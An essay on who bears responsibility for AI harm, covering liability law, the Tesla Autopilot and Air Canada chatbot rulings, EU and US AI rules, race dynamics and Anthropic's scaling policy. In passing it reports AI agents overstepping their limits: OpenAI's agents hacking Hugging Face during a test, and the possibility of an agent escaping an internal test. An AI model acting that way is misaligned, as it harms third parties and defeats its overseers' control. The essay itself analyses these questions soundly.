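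Storrs-Fox argues that the remaining humans may not form a group agent that could be blamed instead. For example, a university's left-handed staff have no goals or decisions as a group apart from the rest of the university, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with machines would not give them any.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, are more sceptical of artificial members. They argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack the necessary autonomy because of its history. If that is right, adding more capable AI systems to a board would never make up for removing the people.

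Some offices already refer to AI systems as colleagues, which may be making the people who work with them less careful. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* describes research in which managers reviewing documents from an "AI employee" were 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves. Asking for another review can be sensible, but it can also be a way to avoid responsibility for the result. One participant said colleagues blamed an AI system named Kevin whenever errors appeared.

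## How does the law divide responsibility for AI harm?

An AI system has no money to pay damages, so an injured claimant has to find a person or company that is legally liable, and there may be several. Courts dealt with harms that have many causes long before AI, mostly by judging each party against its own duty. If a garage fits faulty brakes and the driver then speeds, the speeding does not excuse the garage's work.

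### Carelessness, defects and employees

Negligence is the most general legal basis for compensation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in that position would have been, and thereby caused the harm. More than one defendant can be negligent in the same accident. If a developer skips tests and a hospital ignores warnings about the program, each has been careless, and the other's failure does not make its conduct reasonable.

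Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, but the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In practice, strict liability is often closer to negligence than this suggests. Many American courts call a design defective only if the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, which is close to asking whether it was careless.

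Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employee remains just as liable. The doctrine does not strictly fit AI, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. A claimant would instead have to show that the company was itself negligent or sold a defective product, or persuade a court to treat what the AI did as the company's own act.

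### When one party cannot pay

When several parties are liable, courts need a rule for dividing the damages. Suppose an AI system causes 10 million in damage. A court finds the developer 60% responsible, the integrator that built the model into a product 30%, and the user 10%. The integrator is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim recovers 7 million. Under joint and several liability, each party owes the victim the whole amount, so the victim recovers the full 10 million if the solvent parties can pay it. Whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others.

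| Rule | Developer bears | User bears | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 6 million | 1 million | 7 million |
| Joint and several; the developer pays and recovers only the user's own share | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Joint and several; the developer and user also split the missing share 6 to 1 | 8.57 million | 1.43 million | 10 million |

The choice of rule determines who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay. Joint and several liability can be harsh on a user who was 10% responsible but is the only party with money. Some American states therefore apply it only to defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The developer in the example would still owe the full amount. But if the developer were insolvent, the victim would get only 4 million, because the other two parties fall below the threshold and owe only their own shares.

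Several liability gives critics of system-level framings a better argument than most of those they use. Each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, and the shares must total 100%, so every additional party that a jury finds at fault can reduce what the others pay. A defendant therefore has a financial reason to describe the harm as the product of a very large system. Its duty of care stays the same, but it has less reason to meet that duty if it expects to pay for only part of the harm. Joint and several liability mostly removes this problem for the victim, though the defendants can still dispute contributions among themselves.

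### Tesla's third of the fault

The best-known AI case to divide fault this way involves Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

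Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's cruise control. The claimants argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video. According to the caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and it later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage.

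In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury could still assign him a share. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of that, about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which were not reduced to match Tesla's share of the fault because they are meant to punish its own conduct.

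Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups told the appeals court that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business-friendly law, objected to the punitive damages partly because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible.

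The foundation's point may help Tesla reduce the award, but a finding that McGee drove badly does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot well. A 1932 case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* poses a difficulty for the Chamber's argument. Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what is reasonable. On that view, an AI developer cannot defend poor monitoring merely by showing that its competitors do no better.

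In the Florida civil trial, unlike the criminal case over Uber's crash in Tempe, one jury judged both the driver's and the manufacturer's conduct, and finding one at fault did not clear the other.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page on the site, where Air Canada stated that it did not give these reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

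Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it could not be liable for what an agent, servant or representative said, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ruled that this was negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees.

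Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy because the airline published the chatbot under its own name and had the correct policy on its own site. The tribunal did not have to decide what the airline might recover from whoever supplied the software. That question did not concern Moffatt, which is an advantage of first holding the company that deals with the public responsible.

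### Paired duties in the EU's AI Act

Both decisions came after the harm. The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, and the heaviest fall on providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses the system in its work. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, many of the provider's duties have a matching duty for the deployer.

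| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Data | Control the quality of the data used to train and test the system | Ensure that the data it feeds in is relevant, where it controls that data |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
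| Use | Assess the risks and write instructions | Follow the instructions, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse evidence of how the system performs | Watch it in operation and tell the provider about risks |

A provider that wrote bad instructions is not excused because the deployer ignored them. The deployer's oversight duty also requires more than having a person present, the arrangement Htin criticized, but a regulator would have to check that the overseer really has the necessary authority. Fines for breaking these duties do not go to injured people. They can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

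Under the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruitment agency that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants has to meet the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the agency would owe duties it lacks the information to carry out. A system-safety analyst would count that as a defect in the control structure, even though the Act specifies who is responsible.

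Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Compensation in the EU

The main new law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for its defects, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is also liable as a manufacturer.

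The directive adopts joint and several liability. In the earlier example, if the developer and the integrator both count as manufacturers of a defective product, an injured bystander could recover the full 10 million from the developer. The user's carelessness would not reduce that sum, although the bystander's own carelessness could.

The directive also partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for compensation. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and the preamble says a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to a person's property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, and companies cannot claim at all. The executive stranded by Matthias's elevator would therefore still get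 nothing for his missed meeting. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, so an agent that escapes from an internal test may fall outside the directive.

The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. In some cases, once a claimant had shown that a company breached a relevant duty, courts would have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A person whom a biased program rejects for a job therefore still depends on other EU rules and 27 countries' own laws. Incidents involving AI agents, including during testing, have since renewed calls for a European liability law, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced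 AI?*

### What American lawmakers propose

In the United States, the Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability laws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks these laws would work better than new rules. But few precedents show who must pay when an agent goes rogue, or how careful a developer has to be.

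The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would settle part of this question. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further (Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

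Third parties have the weakest position under current law because they have no contract with the developer and never agreed to the risk. One example is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked during a test. Under a bill that Congress has not passed, OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that nobody had told the agents to do it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

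Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposes making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The division is clear, but recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would also extend criminal liability for hacking to the developers and operators of AI agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written with human culprits in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

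Under another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may have to stand in for a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek repayment of the developer's share, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This helps the victim, but the deployer may recover little from a bankrupt developer. An Illinois bill, *SB3444* (2026), would instead shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

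Supporters of strict liability object to such defences. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than what paperwork would keep a prosecutor from proving a breach. It considers the strongest objection to strict liability to be that it would slow innovation, and replies that developers would pay only for harm they cause. That reply is less convincing if developers cannot charge for all the benefits their models bring, because they would then pay for all the harm but earn only part of the value.

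Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, the threat of further damages gives it little extra reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying on liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier AI, and in some respects perverse, because society depends so much on developers to discover the risks. Under a negligence rule, for example, a company's own research into a danger can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work beforehand.

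### Proof, contracts and open-weight models

A clear rule about who pays does not help a claimant who cannot prove what happened. The developer usually holds the test results and the deployer the logs, and the victim has neither. The EU's new directive allows courts to order disclosure, and to presume a defect if the defendant refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation would also reduce responsible developers' exposure. That is plausible when the records show care, but Boeing's records mostly helped its critics.

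American courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on proving causation when several careless people might have caused one injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a companion, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose it was. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he was not the cause. The same reasoning could help someone injured by one of two carelessly built AI components. It would help less in a long supply chain where most companies took proper care, because the court relied on both hunters having been negligent.

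Contracts can shift liability regardless of who was at fault. If the integrator in the example were solvent but had promised to cover the developer's liability, it would pay 9 million of the 10 million, despite being only 30% responsible. Small firms may have little choice about signing such terms. A model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability. The EU's directive stops companies from using contracts to avoid what they owe an injured person, but largely leaves them free to decide among themselves who pays. That protects victims, but it may leave the developer, which is best placed to fix the model, with little reason to do so.

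Responsibility is even harder to assign for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for the product's defects, but if the company is too small to pay compensation, the victim may have nobody else to claim it from.

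Under the Future of Life Institute's model law, a frontier developer remains the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. People remove safeguards from open models often enough that a developer can foresee it, so many developers would stay liable. Some might then stop publishing their models, and researchers and small companies would lose access. If only the person who altered the model were liable, a victim might have to find an anonymous user abroad.

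## Who has a duty to act on structural AI risk?

A court can usually look for someone who was careless or sold a defective product. That is harder with structural risk, which can arise even when every developer behaves reasonably given what the others are doing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a structural perspective to supplement the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on a single agent, such as an impatient engineer or a malicious user, who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The structural perspective starts with situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

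One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines, a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Nobody would have misused AI, and AI might play no part in the fighting.

Their other main example, Uber's crash in Tempe, fits less well. They write that engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The NTSB later gave more technical reasons for turning it off. But even if those pressures were a structural cause of the crash, Uber could have greatly reduced the risk on its own, as its later reforms showed.

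Calling a risk "structural" can make it harder to see who is responsible. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote DeepMind's safety plan, noted that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

### A race between two developers

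Suppose two developers each decide whether to be cautious, by taking time to test and secure new models, or to race. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the developers, leaving out effects on the public.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been cautious.

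Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied the term to the AI industry after 1,171 employees of leading developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

A government could change the result by penalizing racing, for example. With these payoffs, any penalty greater than 1 makes caution the better choice whatever the other developer does.

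Playing many rounds can also help, because each developer can stay cautious for as long as the other does. A developer that breaks away gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Caution is stable if both developers think each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. This fails if a developer could win such a large lead in one round that there would be no next round, which some people expect from AI systems that improve their successors.

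A conditional promise could work too. Suppose A can bind itself to be cautious if and only if B is, and each can see what the other does. B then gets 3 for being cautious and 2 for racing, so B is cautious. The promise has to be binding, because once B is cautious, A would gain by breaking it.

Finally, the payoffs might be wrong. If each developer believes that a rushed model could ruin it along with everyone else, racing alone might be worth only 2.5. Neither developer would then want to race against a cautious rival, and each would mainly need reassurance that the other was being cautious too.

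The table explains why a developer might race, but it doesn't show that racing is permissible. A factory may save money by dumping waste in a river, but that doesn't make the dumping permissible.

### "If we stop, others will continue"

Developers who reject a duty to stop often rely on an argument like this:

1. If we stop, our rivals will continue.
2. The harm will therefore be about as likely whether we stop or not.
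3. We have a duty to stop only if stopping would make the harm less likely.
4. So we have no duty to stop.

Philosophers have debated the same reasoning about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considered driving a car with high fuel consumption for fun on a Sunday afternoon. One drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, and he found no defensible moral principle that made it wrong. He still thought individuals should press their governments to act.

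A leading AI developer has only a few rivals, and they watch it closely, so the claim that its choices make no difference is much less plausible than it is for a Sunday driver.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) challenges the second step. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change his order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will do so should expect, on average, to cause the order of one chicken. Mark Budolfson objects that in a real supply chain, waste and spare stock absorb small changes in demand, so one purchase may matter far less than this suggests. That objection is weaker where there are only a few developers.

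For example, suppose a pause by one developer has a 1% chance of leading its rivals to pause and so preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. The pause would save 10,000 lives on average, which would justify a very expensive delay. But if the pause also had a 2% chance of causing a similar disaster by letting a careless rival take the lead, it would cause 10,000 more deaths than it prevented on average. By Kagan's reasoning, the developer can't easily excuse itself by saying that a pause would make no difference, but whether it should pause depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

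Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives reasons to reject the third step. He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. In another case, two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each could say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

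If several developers each cut a few days from their safety tests because the others did, all of them could be acting wrongly under Parfit's principle. The principle is harder to apply to a developer that sincerely claims to reduce the total risk by taking part, because the developer's critics and defenders disagree about whether its work counts as one of the harmful acts.

Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out a duty to stop alone. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers can be responsible for failing to organise, for example when passengers on a train could jointly stop an assault and do not. Stephanie Collins calls the individual version a "collectivization duty", roughly a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. AI developers are much better placed to organise than train passengers, because there are only a few of them and they already employ lobbyists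 and belong to industry groups.

A developer that says it cannot stop alone therefore has a reason to seek an agreement. Its excuse is weaker if it has encouraged the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology leaders promoted the story of a race between the United States and China, and that they benefit from it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

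### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory for cases like this in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). One of her examples is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she cannot afford the deposit on a flat near her work. Nobody Sandy deals with has treated her unfairly, but many people's ordinary, accepted decisions about housing have together put her in this position.

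Young thought the usual "liability model", which assigns responsibility to people whose faults caused a harm, was not enough by itself for structural injustice. In her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. They can meet it only by acting with others. She kept the liability model for people who commit specific wrongs.

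Four considerations help each person work out what to do:

- Power is how much influence they have over the structure.
- Privilege is how much they benefit from it.
- Interest is how much they would gain from changing it. This gives victims some responsibility too, partly because they often know best what needs to change.
- Collective ability is whether they already belong to an organisation that could act.

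A leading AI developer has a great deal of power, because its rivals respond to its release dates, and a great deal of privilege, because it profits from its position. A legislator has power and collective ability, but usually much less to gain from the race. Most members of the public have a strong interest in avoiding a disaster but little power over it unless they vote or organise. So a shared responsibility can be quite unequal. But Young's considerations don't determine what a particular developer should do now, and critics of system-level framings could reasonably call that a gap.

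Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection in her foreword to Young's book. She argued that if people had a duty to work for change last year and did nothing, it seems right to blame them this year. Young allowed criticism of such people but resisted calling them guilty, because she thought blame made people defensive and kept them looking backwards. Nussbaum replied that this lets people off indefinitely for failing to act, because they are only ever responsible for what they do next.

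Nussbaum's objection applies especially strongly to AI developers. Blame might discourage a shopper from thinking about sweatshops, but a company with a legal department can cope with criticism. If a developer promised to propose common testing standards by a certain date, outsiders could check whether it had done so and hold it accountable if it had not.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

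Anthropic's safety policy once contained a commitment that did not depend on its rivals. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

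Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on several developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3.0 still commits the company to some actions whatever its rivals do. For example, the company will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Three other commitments depend on competitors. In these, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

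| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
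| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A conditional promise was one way out of the two-developer race, so a commitment that depends on rivals is not necessarily an evasion. But that promise had to be binding, and each developer had to be able to see what the other did. Anthropic decides for itself whether its conditions hold, and says it will often lack the information to be sure. One careless competitor is also enough to cancel the commitment in the second row.

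Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it may be the current one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Version 3.0 does add a check on the argument that others will continue anyway. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The requirement partly meets Nussbaum's objection because it produces a dated record of whether Anthropic worked for a collective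 solution, although Anthropic writes the record itself.

Later revisions have kept this approach. Anthropic (2026) explains that version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is different from having a duty to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, repeats the argument about collective action and revises the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An expected doubling in the pace of progress can now meet the threshold, as well as an observed one.

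According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company's plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and having at least one outside expert review its risk reports, but it does not include a pause.

### Slowing down anyway

Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next models, by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 staff to safety work. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using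 that model for research on improving later ones.

Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and the rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not panic. OpenAI had also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face hack. Developers can slow down by degrees, which the table of payoffs leaves out. The claim that no company can afford to slow down alone is too strong, though these examples do not show that one company could afford to stop for a year.

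In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Until then, he hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which Anthropic practice won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

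He also concedes that being in the lead makes this strategy work better but speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) gives more weight to that acceleration, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race when it races to set a good example, and that its safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". By Kagan's reasoning, both effects count, and Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence for only one of them.

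Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use Amodei's argument. If every developer does, they all race, though at most one of them can be right about being the most careful. The argument is more convincing from a company that lets outsiders check its safeguards.

### Governments and employees

Governments can impose a penalty on every developer in their territory, which no company can do, so by Young's standards they have one of the strongest duties to act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say collective rules require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor those lines, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. They think the main obstacle within a country is usually that regulators lack resources and competence.

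No authority stands above countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. His position is conditional in much the same way as Anthropic's. Countries have still cooperated at times, as in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

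The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides the work according to who can do it. A single company can give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally. Companies in democracies would have to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and they would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Only governments can negotiate with authoritarian states. Admitting evaluators makes the other steps easier, because rivals will not rely on a conditional promise they cannot check.

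The fear of falling behind China is a better argument against a long American pause than against a short one. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay across the American industry would use up part of that lead, while a two-year pause could use up all of it.

The argument that "others will continue" also applies to individual employees, since a company can often replace an engineer who resigns. Employees have more influence when they act together. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, the kind of step a duty to build an agreement would require.

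Signing that request probably meets more of a junior engineer's duty than an executive's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A lab leader who believes this can also argue for slowing down inside the lab, but this will achieve little if nobody there has clear authority to pause a model.

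Employees can also report what they see. *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, in the South China Morning Post, describes a letter in which current and former staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, and promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible violations of the policy. But Anthropic has also made some of its commitments conditional, which leaves fewer ways to break them. An engineer who thinks the company should pause can still say so, but may no longer be able to point to a broken promise.
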